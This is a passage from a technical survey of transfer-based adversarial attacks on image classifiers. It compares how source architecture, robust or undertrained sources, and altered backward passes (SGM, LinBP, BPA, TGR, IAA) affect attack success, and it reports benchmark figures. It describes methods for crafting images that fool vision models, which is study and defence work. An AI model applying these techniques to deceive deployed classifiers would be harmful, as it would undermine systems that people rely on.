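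|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 32.7% | 13.2% | 42.1% |
| BEiT-B | 33.7% | 14.1% | 42.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 33.6% | 18.9% | 42.5% |
| Swin-B | 45.2% | 27.7% | 48.7% |
| DeiT-B | 36.6% | 20.7% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 35.7% | 15.3% | 52.4% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 53.0% | 34.8% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19 | 48.3% | 25.9% | 57.1% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 46.6% | 22.0% | 67.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 58.6% | 34.9% | 69.7% |

ResNet-50 is three points behind ViT-B on the original nine targets and ten points behind on the additional networks. ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows design principles from transformers, does about as well as the best transformers, while EfficientNetV2, another modern CNN, does worse than ResNet-50. With an L2 budget of 5, ResNet-50 and ViT-B are almost level on the nine targets, at 43.1% and 43.4%. The order also depends on the gradient rule, and ResNet-50 comes first with plain I-FGSM under the L∞ norm.

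The choice among these sources hardly matters against adversarially trained targets. Li and colleagues tested three such networks, whose average accuracy stayed between 93.6% and 96.2% whichever of the ten sources supplied the adversarial images.

More recent comparisons cover only one direction of the asymmetry. *Season* crafts its adversarial examples on five CNNs and no transformer, and Wang and colleagues use ResNet-50 as the source for most of their 2026 benchmark. In both, examples crafted on CNNs still transfer less well to transformers than to CNNs. With momentum and ResNet-50 as the source, *Season* reports an average success rate of 79.5% on five CNNs, 45.7% on Swin-T and 29.3% on ViT-B. This evidence leaves open whether newer transformers still transfer better to CNNs than CNNs do to them.

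### A better source or a harder target?

A difference between the two directions can come from the target as well as the source. For two networks A and B with input gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$, the first-order formula for a transferred L2 step gives

$$\text{gain from A to B} = \varepsilon \lVert g_B \rVert_2 \cos(g_A, g_B), \qquad \text{gain from B to A} = \varepsilon \lVert g_A \rVert_2 \cos(g_A, g_B) .$$

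The cosine is the same in both directions, so in this approximation the asymmetry depends only on the length of the target's gradient. Attacks might transfer better from ViT-B to ResNet-50 than the reverse because ResNet-50's loss changes more for the same change to the image. The two networks may also need different increases in loss before their predicted labels change.

White-box FGSM, which takes a single step using the target's own gradient, gives a rough measure of how easy each target is to attack. In ImageNet tests by Mahmood and colleagues, it left ResNet-50 with 11.8% accuracy and ViT-B with 23.1%. ResNet-50 was the easier target, which fits the direction of the asymmetry between the two models.

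The approximation fails the same check for BiT-50. White-box FGSM left BiT-50 with 28.7% accuracy, so it is slightly harder to fool than ViT-B in one step. Under the approximation, transfer from ViT-B to BiT-50 should therefore be slightly weaker than the reverse. Instead, attacks made on ViT-B fool BiT-50 on 40.8% of images, and attacks made on BiT-50 fool ViT-B on 9.8%. Something about the source must matter too, perhaps its gradients away from the original image, which an iterative attack uses but the approximation leaves out.

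### Similarity, size and accuracy

Similar architecture explains only part of transfer. It accounts for the high success rates within families, but it can't explain why attacks transfer better from one network to another than in reverse, because similarity is the same in both directions. It also predicts poorly within families. DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B, yet it keeps more accuracy against images from ViT-B (28.8%) than Swin-B does (23.3%), although Swin restricts most of its attention to small windows. BiT-50 is close to ResNet-50 in design, but its images fool ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time, far less often than images from ViT-B do.

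A network that combines both designs gives mixed evidence. Attacks made on Mahmood and colleagues' hybrid fooled ResNet-164 on 29.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 14.0% to 19.9% for the three pure transformers, as similarity would predict. On CIFAR-100 the hybrid's rate was only 9.9%, within the pure transformers' range of 7.5% to 14.0%.

Depth and capacity seem to matter little. ViT-L has 24 layers and ViT-B has 12, but on ImageNet their success rates against each of the two ResNets differ by less than one point. Li and colleagues also attacked from ResNet-152 with the five-technique rule. On the nine targets that ResNet-50 attacks, the average remaining accuracy is 34.3% for ResNet-152 and 35.7% for ResNet-50, so tripling the depth lowers the targets' accuracy by 1.4 points. A larger source can even do worse. The largest BiT model in the ImageNet tests fools ResNet-50 on 15.1% of images,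 compared with 24.7% for BiT-50.

Patch size may matter more than depth for transformers. On CIFAR-10, attacks made on ViT-B with 32-pixel patches fooled a BiT model on 60.8% of images, compared with 43.4% for 16-pixel patches. A ViT-L that takes 512 × 512 images was a weaker source against ResNet-50 than the 224 × 224 version (28.4% versus 43.7%), but this may be a side effect of changing the image size. Su and colleagues found that resizing adversarial images can greatly reduce transfer, so they cropped or padded them instead.

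Accuracy on ordinary images is also a poor guide to how well a network works as a source. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests, ViT-B and BiT-50 classify 80.3% and 79.9% of ImageNet images correctly, but ViT-B is a much better source against both ResNets. In the 2018 comparison, VGG-16 was one of the two best sources, although its accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 82.7% for NASNet.

### Smooth gradients

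"Smooth" has two meanings here. A loss is smooth if its gradient changes slowly as the image changes. A gradient is smooth across the image if neighbouring pixels have similar derivatives.

According to Zhao and colleagues, methods that refine the source network assume that a smoother source should produce images that transfer better. Experiments that alter one network can test this, but comparisons between architectures provide only indirect evidence. Three of Li and colleagues' ten sources, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3, use the ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, while the other seven use smooth units. Attacks from the ReLU sources leave the 15 additional networks with an average accuracy of 59.7%, compared with 49.6% for attacks from the other seven. But MLP-Mixer and EfficientNetV2 have smooth units and still do worse than ResNet-50, so smooth units alone don't make a good source.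 They also don't guarantee a smooth loss, because a deep network made entirely of smooth units can still curve sharply.

### Texture and shape

The second kind of smoothness is central to *Season*, which assumes that CNNs recognise objects largely by local texture, such as fur, while vision transformers rely more on overall shape. If so, an attack on a CNN would put much of its perturbation into fine patterns that a transformer largely ignores.

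Wang, Gao and Xu support this by comparing the input gradient's energy at high spatial frequencies (fine detail) with its energy at low ones (broad patterns). The high-frequency energy is 1.75 times the low-frequency energy for ResNet-50 and 0.88 times for ViT-B. The difference is large, but it comes from only one network of each kind, and fine detail includes the sharp edges of an object's outline as well as texture.

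*Season* turns the premise into a gradient rule, which it adds to existing attacks. The rule blurs the gradient $g$ with a small Gaussian kernel to get a low-frequency part, $g^L$, and treats the rest, $g^H = g - g^L$, as texture. It then reduces $g^H$ to 70% of its strength everywhere except at the 15% of pixels where the source's gradient on the original image is smallest, which it takes to be background. Each part builds up its own momentum and its own change to the image, $\delta^L$ and $\delta^H$. Before adding them, the attack removes from $\delta^H$ anything that points along $\delta^L$:

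$$\hat\delta^H = \delta^H - \frac{\delta^H \cdot \delta^L}{\lVert \delta^L \rVert_2^2}\, \delta^L .$$

With ResNet-50 as the source, the gradient rule raised the average success rate of eight attacks by 6.6 points. The average gain was 7.0 points on the five CNNs and 5.9 points on the two transformers, although the CNNs had less room for improvement. If the rule worked by preserving the broad patterns that transformers need, the gains should have been larger on the transformers.

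TI and SI gain the most, about 16 points. Most of that may come from momentum, which *Season* adds and their baselines probably lack, since both baselines score well below plain momentum. The three attacks that already used momentum gain 3.6 points on the transformers and 2.4 on the CNNs. That fits the premise better, but the difference is small and could come from the CNNs' higher starting point.

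*Season* describes the version of TI that smooths the gradient, so TI's results are another test of the texture explanation. TI matches momentum on ViT-B, at 29.3% each, and is about 13 points behind it on the CNNs, as the explanation predicts. But TI is also 14 points behind momentum on Swin-T, which doesn't fit the explanation because Swin-T is a transformer too.

### Architecture or training?

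The networks in all these comparisons differ in training as well as architecture. Li and colleagues point out that ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B have the same architecture but were trained differently. DeiT uses heavy data augmentation to learn from a smaller image collection, and BEiT is first trained to fill in hidden parts of images. On the 15 additional targets, attacks made with DeiT-B leave accuracy 6.7 points higher than attacks made with ViT-B. With SE, an attack designed for transformers, DeiT-B becomes the best source of the three on the original nine targets, leaving 18.6% accuracy, compared with 24.7% for BEiT-B and 35.9% for ViT-B. This 17-point spread within one architecture is wider than the gap between ViT-B and VGG-19 under the five-technique rule.

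Comparing BiT-50 with ResNet-50 raises the same problem among CNNs. Adversarial images made on ResNet-50 fool ResNet-152 86.7% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those made on BiT-50. BiT-50's larger training set is one possible reason for the gap, but BiT models also use different normalisation layers, so even comparing these two similar networks does not isolate the effect of training.

Separating the explanations would take networks that differ in one respect at a time. Researchers could train several architectures on the same data with the same recipe, train each of them again with other recipes, and test every source on a fixed set of targets that includes none of the sources. If the ranking followed the recipe, architecture would matter less than it now appears to. Each remaining explanation also makes its own prediction:

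- **Capacity:** making one design deeper or wider should steadily change its strength as a source.
- **Smoothness:** replacing the ReLU in one CNN with a smooth unit and retraining it should improve transfer to every family, provided that the loss does become smoother.
- **Texture:** training a CNN on images with scrambled textures should reduce the fine detail in its gradient and improve transfer to transformers more than to ordinary CNNs.

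To separate source strength from target weakness, the same study would also need to report each target's gradient length and its accuracy under white-box attacks at several small budgets.

### Which ResNet-50?

Two networks with the same name can be trained differently. Wang and colleagues warn that torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained networks, has updated its ResNet weights. The new weights come from training with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, so the same attack can look stronger against the old ones. When a ResNet is the source, the update also changes its gradients, which may alter transfer to every other network.

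Two papers from 2026 report very different results for networks with the same names. Both use "ResNet-50" as the source network and run ten steps of momentum with a budget of 16/255. Wang and colleagues report success rates of 53.4% on MobileNet-v2 and 14.5% on ViT, while *Season* reports 76.7% and 29.3%. The papers use different images and slightly different step sizes, so any difference in weights may explain only part of the gap. Still, the gap is larger than the differences between many rules that researchers rank against each other.

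Wang and colleagues recommend loading the updated weights with the library's "DEFAULT" setting, which selects whichever weights are marked as best in the installed version. The same setting could therefore load different weights after an update. Recording the exact name of the weights avoids that problem and lets later researchers check whether an unexpected result comes from the architecture or from its training.

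## What does altering the source's training or backward pass change?

After choosing an architecture, an attacker can still change the source network by retraining it, fine-tuning it, or altering only its backward pass.

### Slightly robust sources

Adversarial training looks for the change to each training image that raises the loss most within a budget, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image:

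$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) .$$

The training budget $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ determines how robust the network becomes. It is separate from the attack's own budget and can be far smaller.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, crafted targeted images on versions of ResNet-50 with different training budgets, measured in the L2 norm. The gradient rule was the same throughout: 300 steps with DI, smoothed gradients (TI) and momentum, and an attack budget of 16/255. The targets included eight CNNs, a ViT and CLIP, a network trained to match images with short texts, which classifies an image by choosing the label whose text fits best. These are the success rates for two of the losses they tried:

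| Loss | Training budget | Eight CNNs, average | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 (standard training) | 43.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Logit | 0.1 | 72.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Logit | 1 | 57.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| Cross-entropy | 0 (standard training) | 12.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 53.5% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 61.2% | 29.9% | 19.9% |

A training budget of 0.1, spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, would change each by only about 0.07 brightness steps, while the attack can change each by 16. Training the source with this budget still makes the attack with the logit loss more than eight times as successful on ViT. At a budget of 1, this attack's average success on the CNNs falls again, and two of them, DenseNet-121 and NASNet-Large, are harder to fool than with the standard source.

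Springer and colleagues report a peak for CNN targets at a training budget of about 0.1. This holds for the logit loss, but with cross-entropy the CNN average is higher at 1 than at 0.1. The best budget therefore depends on the loss as well as the target.

They explain the peak in terms of the features that networks use. A feature is the value of one unit in the layer before the logits, and it is non-robust if a small change to the image can easily alter it. Standard networks rely on a mixture of robust and non-robust features, and any two of them may share few features. On this account, the features of a slightly robust network overlap with those of every standard network. A strongly robust network ignores many of the non-robust features that standard targets use, so an attack on it doesn't change those features.

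To test this, they crafted images to match chosen values in that layer instead of a chosen label. These images transferred to standard networks much better when the source was slightly robust than when it was standard or more robust. However, a smoother loss could produce the same result, because these images also come from gradient steps on the source.

The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues includes two robust sources, RFA and RFA2, in untargeted attacks. RFA has twice the training budget of the benchmark's two L∞ defences. Its adversarial images fool DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 slightly less often than those from an ordinary ResNet-50 (77.7% and 68.7%, against 79.6% and 72.7%), but they fool ViT 73.3% of the time instead of 21.2%. RFA2, which its label suggests is robust under the L2 norm, improves transfer to all four targets and reaches 99.1% on DenseNet-121. More robustness can therefore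 hurt transfer to ordinary CNNs while helping transfer to a transformer, as in the targeted experiments.

Part of RFA's strength probably comes from changing the image more. Its root-mean-square change, converted from the reported signal-to-noise ratios, is 15.1/255, close to the cap of 16/255, compared with 10.0/255 for the ordinary source. This suggests that the gradient's signs stay much steadier from step to step with RFA. RFA2 changes the image by only 11.2/255, so most of its advantage must come from a better direction.

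### Smoothness against similarity

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the peak by two properties that adversarial training moves in opposite directions: the smoothness of the source and gradient alignment, which they call gradient similarity. They measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels, averaged over images. A smaller eigenvalue means a smoother source.

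One study trained sources with a range of L2 budgets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-label subset of ImageNet. As the budget grew, the sources became steadily smoother and their gradients less like those of standard targets. Success rates rose at small budgets and fell at larger ones.

An invented example shows how this can produce a peak. Suppose the cosine at the original image is 0.30 for a standard source, 0.25 for a slightly robust one and 0.10 for a strongly robust one, and that 40%, 80% and 95% of it, respectively, remains as the attack moves the image. The remaining cosines are then 0.12, 0.20 and 0.095. The slightly robust source has the highest, although it starts with a lower cosine than the standard source and keeps a smaller share of it than the strongly robust one.

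Zhang and colleagues also adapt a lower bound on the probability of transfer that depends on both properties. Similarity enters through the term $\sqrt{2 - 2S}$, the distance between two gradients scaled to length 1. $S$ is the lowest cosine between the gradients on any image, so a single image with badly aligned gradients can make the bound useless. The bound shows whether each property should raise or lower the probability of transfer, but it probably guarantees little for real networks.

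They attribute the falling similarity to a shift in the training data. Natural images occupy a thin region, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values, and altered images tend to lie off it. A network trained on altered images learns a different distribution from the standard target, and a larger training budget increases the difference.

Data augmentation shifts the training data too, so Zhang and colleagues used it to test the idea without adversarial training. They tried mixing two images (Mixup), pasting part of one image into another (CutMix), blanking out a patch (Cutout) and softening the labels (label smoothing). All four lowered gradient similarity, generally by more when the augmentation was stronger, and made the source worse for transfer attacks. Label smoothing is the most informative case because it made the sources transfer worse even though it also made them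 smoother on both datasets.

These results contradict the simple advice to choose the smoothest source. They may also explain why DeiT-B, which was trained with heavy augmentation, was a weaker source than ViT-B under the five-technique rule, but they don't explain why it was the stronger source with an attack designed for transformers.

An attacker can also smooth a source without altering its training data. Penalising the length of the input gradient, or the derivatives of the logits, made sources smoother faster and more reliably than methods that act on the weights. But the smoothest sources were not always the best, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights surrounded by others with low training loss, produced less smooth sources with higher gradient similarity. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining SAM with one of the two input penalties, and report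 that the combinations clearly beat earlier ways of building a source.

### Robust sources across architectures

Nearly all of these experiments use one or two source architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) trained 36 architectures adversarially, with an L∞ budget of 2/255, and tested transfer on a selection of them. The sources were small networks from four families and the targets were eight larger networks. Each source and target had a standard and a robust version. The attack, MIG, combines momentum with integrated gradients and was run on 2,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255.

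Before the attack, the eight standard targets have an average accuracy of 78.3%. Afterwards it depends on the source as follows, and a lower figure means a stronger attack:

| Source | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 28.5% | 23.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 40.0% | 28.2% |
| ViT-Tiny | 40.2% | 34.9% |
| Average | 32.9% | 26.6% |

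Adversarial training improves all four sources against standard targets, and improves them much more when the target is also robust. But architecture matters at least as much here, since an EfficientNet-B0 with standard training is a better source than the robust versions of the other three networks.

The robust source produces stronger attacks in 27 of the 32 pairs with a standard target. In four of the five exceptions, the architectures are closely related, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, or ViT-Tiny and ViT-B. For example, attacks from the standard EfficientNet-B0 reduce EfficientNet-B7's accuracy to 14.4%, while attacks from the robust one reduce it to 22.9%. Attacks on a closely related network can apparently exploit details that the two networks share, and adversarial training removes some of those details from the source.

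The gain is larger when the source and target come from different architecture families. Switching the three CNN sources to their robust versions lowers the accuracy of ViT-B by 17.7 points on average, compared with 5.1 points for the seven CNN targets. *Defense That Attacks* attributes this to robust networks relying more on whole objects and less on local texture. Its evidence is integrated-gradient maps for a few networks, which illustrate the explanation but don't test it. The map for the robust DenseNet-121 highlights an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the map for the standard version highlights feathers and patches of background.

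The networks being compared also differ in more than the adversarial images used in training. The standard networks came pretrained from TensorFlow's library, whereas the researchers trained the robust CNNs themselves without data augmentation. If augmentation harms a source, as Zhang and colleagues found, its absence could account for some of the gain. The researchers also used only one training budget, so their results can't show which budget works best. Changing every pixel value by 2/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 3, well above the budgets that worked best for targeted attacks, although budgets in different norms are only roughly comparable.

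### Stopping early

Stopping ordinary training early also gives a smoother source and takes less compute. Miller and Vosoughi call a network undertrained if it has gone through fewer epochs (passes over the training data) than the version with the lowest loss on held-out images, and has a higher loss than that version. Their networks reached the lowest loss between epochs 80 and 89. In CIFAR-10 attacks from one ResNet-18 on another, the best sources came from epochs 20 to 40.

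These early sources worked best against targets at almost every stage of training, so their advantage doesn't come from being at the same stage as the target. For all but one of the attacks tested, the best epoch for a given source was also the same for every target architecture. An attacker can therefore choose the epoch by testing on other networks, without access to the real target.

The benefit of undertraining the source varies with its architecture. In momentum attacks on ImageNet with a budget of 0.05, replacing a fully trained DenseNet-121 source with an undertrained one lowers the average accuracy of four networks of other designs from 21.8% to 10.2%. With MobileNetV2 as the source, the same change barely affects accuracy, which goes from 26.5% to 26.7%. MobileNetV2 was the only one of five architectures whose loss had no dip in curvature partway through training, which fits the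 idea that a smoother loss causes the benefit.

After epoch 30, gradient similarity between source and target rises sharply and transfer improves. The training schedule cuts the learning rate tenfold at that epoch, so the best stopping point probably depends on the schedule as much as on the number of epochs. For many pairs, similarity then stays high while transfer gets worse, so something else must explain the later decline, and curvature is the obvious candidate. In a regression that also includes a constant for each source, similarity and curvature together account for 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy. But both change during the same training runs, so the regression cannot show that either one causes transfer.

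Early stopping gave no benefit when the source was already robust. One explanation is that adversarial training had already smoothed the loss.

### Fine-tuning towards the data

The distribution relevant attack (DRA) fine-tunes a trained source so that its gradient follows the data instead of the quirks of one classifier. Let $p(x \mid y)$ be the density of images with label $y$, which is high for typical images of that class. The gradient of its logarithm points from an image towards more typical ones. As Wang and colleagues describe it, DRA keeps the usual classification loss and adds the distance between this gradient and that of the network's own log-probability. With a squared distance and a weight $\lambda$, the training loss is

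$$\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\,\big\lVert s_\theta(x) - \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) \big\rVert_2^2, \qquad s_\theta(x) = \nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x) .$$

An untargeted attack moves the image against $s_\theta$. If the two gradients match, each step makes the image less typical of its class in the data, and any network that has learned the class should become less confident. Ordinary training only requires the network to separate the labels, not to match the gradients, so its gradient can point in directions that have no effect on other networks.

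Nobody knows the density $p(x \mid y)$, but integration by parts turns the average squared distance into an expression without it, apart from a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert s_\theta - \nabla_x \log p \big\rVert_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s_\theta \rVert_2^2 + 2\,\nabla_x \cdot s_\theta\big] + \text{constant} .$$

The first term on the right is the squared length of the input gradient, since $s_\theta$ is the negative of that gradient. Reducing the distance therefore favours short input gradients, as does one of the penalties that Zhang and colleagues tested. This may be why DRA, like a robust source, also does well against robust targets.

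DRA averages 86.4% in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where plain momentum averages 38.3%. After fine-tuning, DRA needs no more gradients per image than plain momentum, while most of the stronger gradient rules need more. But the attacker needs suitable training images. The benchmark's targets were trained on ImageNet, and DRA might help less against a network trained on different data.

Other fine-tuning methods raise the average by less. Adversarial weight tuning (AWT) adjusts the weights during the attack to flatten the peaks of the loss, and averages 74.4%. Model alignment (MA) trains the source to match the predictions of a second, independently trained network, and averages 66.1%. The dark surrogate model (DSM) learns from the probabilities that a pretrained network assigns to all labels, on images altered with CutMix, and averages 58.3%.

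### Which paths carry the gradient

The skip gradient method (SGM) favours the gradient that comes through skip connections. A block with a skip connection, called a residual block, computes $z + f(z)$, where $f$ stands for the block's layers, so its derivative is $1 + f'(z)$. SGM multiplies $f'$ by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 in the backward pass and leaves the 1, which belongs to the skip connection, as it is. For two blocks in a row, with $z_1 = z_0 + f_1(z_0)$ and $z_2 = z_1 + f_2(z_1)$, the true derivative is

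$$\frac{dz_2}{dz_0} = (1 + f_2')(1 + f_1') = 1 + f_1' + f_2' + f_2' f_1' ,$$

and SGM replaces it with

$$(1 + \gamma f_2')(1 + \gamma f_1') = 1 + \gamma f_1' + \gamma f_2' + \gamma^2 f_2' f_1' .$$

Each term is one path from $z_2$ back to $z_0$, and a path through $k$ sets of layers has a weight of $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the path that uses both skip connections keeps its full weight, the two paths through one set of layers keep half of theirs, and the path through both sets keeps a quarter. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks and therefore 65,536 paths. If they all contributed equally to the true gradient, the average path would go through 8 sets of layers, and setting $\gamma = 0.5$ would lower the weighted average to 5.3.

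The change can also reverse the gradient's sign. If $f_1' = 0.8$ and $f_2' = -1.5$, the true derivative is $1.8 \times (-0.5) = -0.9$, while SGM with $\gamma = 0.5$ gives $1.4 \times 0.25 = 0.35$. SGM nevertheless assumes that the short paths have more in common with other networks than the long ones do. This assumption is based on experiments, not on a derivation.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack*, object that SGM uses one fixed factor for every block and every image. Their method, LLTA, gives each block its own factor and searches for factors that make the input gradient short. They argue that a shorter gradient makes the network more linear and that linearity helps transfer. The argument is weak because LLTA changes only the backward pass, which leaves the curvature of the loss unchanged.

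LLTA averages 68.7% in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, and SGM averages 46.5%. But LLTA also resizes the image and combines gradients from many random variations of the factors, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of the choice of factors alone.

### Opening the gates

Linear backpropagation (LinBP) and the backward propagation attack (BPA) change how the gradient passes through nonlinear units. A ReLU blocks the gradient when its input is negative. LinBP lets the gradient through whatever the input, an idea inspired by Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples. BPA uses the derivative of a smooth unit called SiLU, $u/(1+e^{-u})$, which lets part of the gradient through when the input is near zero. The table shows the derivative each method uses. It also includes the simplest form of softplus, a function used in an attack discussed below.

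| Input to the unit | ReLU (true derivative) | LinBP | BPA (SiLU) | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.88 |

Opening all the ReLU gates in a residual block lets more gradient through the layers, which can outweigh the gradient through the skip connection. LinBP therefore scales the layers' part back down. For example, in the block $z + 0.5\max(0, z) + \max(0, -2z)$ at a positive $z$, only the first ReLU is active, so the layers contribute 0.5 and the true derivative is 1.5. With both gates open, the layers contribute $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$. Scaling this by one third gives $-0.5$, which has the right size but the wrong sign, so the block's derivative becomes 0.5 instead of 1.5.

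BPA also softens max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small window. The true backward pass sends the whole gradient to that value, even if another was almost as large. BPA uses softmax weights to divide the gradient among all the values in the window. ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, but it is near the input, so the entire gradient passes through it.

Wang and colleagues report these success rates for attacks that use momentum steps and ResNet-50 as the source. Only the overall average includes results on ResNet-50 itself.

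| Attack | Overall average | Three other CNNs | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum alone | 38.3% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| SGM | 46.5% | 64.9% | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| LinBP | 46.6% | 72.1% | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| BPA | 66.5% | 92.1% | 58.0% | 51.9% |
| DRA | 86.4% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% |

SGM and LinBP have almost the same average, but LinBP does better on CNNs and SGM on transformers. Transformers have skip connections and mostly use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, which could explain the difference.

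BPA gains more than three times as much over plain momentum as LinBP does. BPA's partly open gate keeps more of the true derivative's information than LinBP's always-open gate, because a unit far below its threshold still passes almost nothing. BPA's treatment of max-pooling may also matter, but the benchmark doesn't test the two changes separately. BPA fools the source network, ResNet-50, slightly less often than plain momentum does (96.2% against 99.9%), as one would expect from a less accurate gradient.

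Not every change to the source helps. ANA uses masking and a small extra network to make the source concentrate on critical regions of the image, but it averages 38.2%, no better than momentum alone.

### Backward passes for transformers

In a vision transformer, an attention layer computes a weighted sum for each patch, $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is a vector from patch $j$ and the weight $a_j$ also depends on the image. By the product rule, a small change to the image changes the output by

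$$do = \sum_j a_j\, dv_j + \sum_j v_j\, da_j .$$

PNA ("pay no attention") drops the second sum from the backward pass, treating the attention weights as constants. The gradient then captures how patch content affects the loss, but not how the image affects which patches the network attends to. Like SGM, PNA favours a simpler path. The PNA paper combines it with PatchOut, which drops random patches of the perturbation at each step. PatchOut works on any network, so it is part of the gradient rule.

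A token is the vector that represents one patch. Token gradient regularisation (TGR) keeps every path in the backward pass, but it scales the gradients that leave the attention and other layers and removes the most extreme entries. The idea is that a few very large entries would otherwise dominate the result and are likely to be specific to the source.

With ViT as the source, Wang and colleagues report an average of 53.6% for PNA with PatchOut and 61.7% for TGR. Their comparison of altered sources includes no plain momentum attack from ViT, and the 38.3% for plain momentum is not a fair baseline because it comes from ResNet-50. TGR therefore does better than PNA with PatchOut here, but we can't tell from these results how much either improves on the true gradient.

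BPA with ResNet-50 as the source has higher success rates than TGR with ViT as the source on all three CNNs other than ResNet-50, including 96.9% against 80.3% on VGG-16. TGR does better on two of the three transformers other than ViT, with 75.1% on Swin against 65.3% for BPA. Changing the backward pass raises success rates, but a source from the target's own family still has an advantage.

### Does the source need to be accurate?

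The intrinsic adversarial attack (IAA) makes two changes to ResNet-50, both of which affect the forward and backward passes. It replaces each ReLU with the softplus function, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta u})$, and multiplies the layers in each residual block by a factor $\lambda$. Bayesian optimisation, an automated search, chooses $\beta$ and $\lambda$. The weights come from a network trained without either change, which makes the altered network less accurate. Zhao and colleagues found that it classifies only 34.9% of their test images correctly, compared with 100% for the original. Yet images crafted on it fool DenseNet-121 99.5% of the time, more often than those from any other altered source they tested.

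The table shows all their altered versions of ResNet-50. The accuracy column gives the source's accuracy on unaltered images, and the other columns give success rates after 50 plain steps.

| Source | Accuracy | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| SGM | 100% | 79.1% or 90.3% | 83.0% | 55.4% | 31.8% |
| LinBP | 100% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 40.0% |
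| DSM | 97.6% | 95.7% | 90.8% | 57.3% | 27.3% |
| RFA2 | 96.4% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| RFA | – | 77.7% | 68.7% | 81.1% | 73.3% |
| IAA | 34.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.9% | 50.2% |

An inaccurate source can work because an untargeted attack needs the direction in which the correct label loses probability, and a network can supply that direction even if it ranks another label first. Zhang and colleagues' definition of transfer requires both networks to classify the original image correctly, so under it at most 34.9% of the images in this test could count as transferring from IAA.

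Zhao and colleagues see a clear negative correlation between a source's transferability and its accuracy, but it is based on six sources and depends heavily on IAA. LinBP comes within 1.4 points of IAA on DenseNet-121 without lowering the source's accuracy, and RFA2 beats IAA on Inception-v3 and ViT while losing only 3.6% of the images. Low accuracy is better understood as a side effect of some changes that improve transfer than as a cause of the improvement. High accuracy is no advantage either. In Zhang and colleagues' augmentation experiments, the sources that performed best on new images were the worst for transfer attacks.

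The two figures for SGM on DenseNet-121 come from different tables in the same paper. SGM gets 79.1% in the main results and 90.3% in the comparison of source properties, while the original source gets 79.6% in both. The second table uses a version of SGM with a changed forward pass, which might explain the gap. But it also uses a version of LinBP with a changed forward pass, and LinBP gets 98.1% in both tables.

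The forward change also may not have affected the outputs, because SGM and LinBP match the original network on every property reported, including two measures of interpretability. Shrinking residual layers or removing ReLUs should change a network's outputs noticeably, and IAA, which makes similar changes, loses most of its accuracy. Writing the block as $z + \gamma f(z) + C$ keeps the outputs identical if $C$ equals $(1-\gamma) f(z)$ but is treated as a constant in the backward pass. Fang and colleagues describe LLTA in this form. If the code for the comparison did something similar, its SGM is the ordinary one and the two figures should agree.

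In that case, 79.1% is more likely to be the wrong figure. SGM raises the success rate by 10.3 points on VGG-19, 11.8 on Inception-v3 and 10.6 on ViT. A rise of 10.7 points on DenseNet-121, to 90.3%, fits this pattern, unlike a fall of half a point to 79.1%. The property comparison also has at least one other error: its row labelled "RFA" shows 99.1%, which is the figure for RFA2 in the main results. Only the original code or data could show which DenseNet-121 figure is right.

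IAA itself does much worse in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. It averages 48.1%, barely ahead of SGM and LinBP, and fools ViT on only 19.5% of images. The benchmark's ten steps may be too few, because Zhao and colleagues found that attacks of this type keep improving well beyond ten. The values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$ may also be a cause, because values tuned on one set of ResNet-50 weights may suit another set poorly, and the two benchmarks may not have used the same weights.

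## Are several source networks better than one?

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can craft the image on several source networks at once. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, momentum steps on ResNet-50 alone fool the four transformers on an average of 22.8% of images. The same steps on four CNNs together (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) fool them on 54.4%.

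### Probabilities, logits or losses

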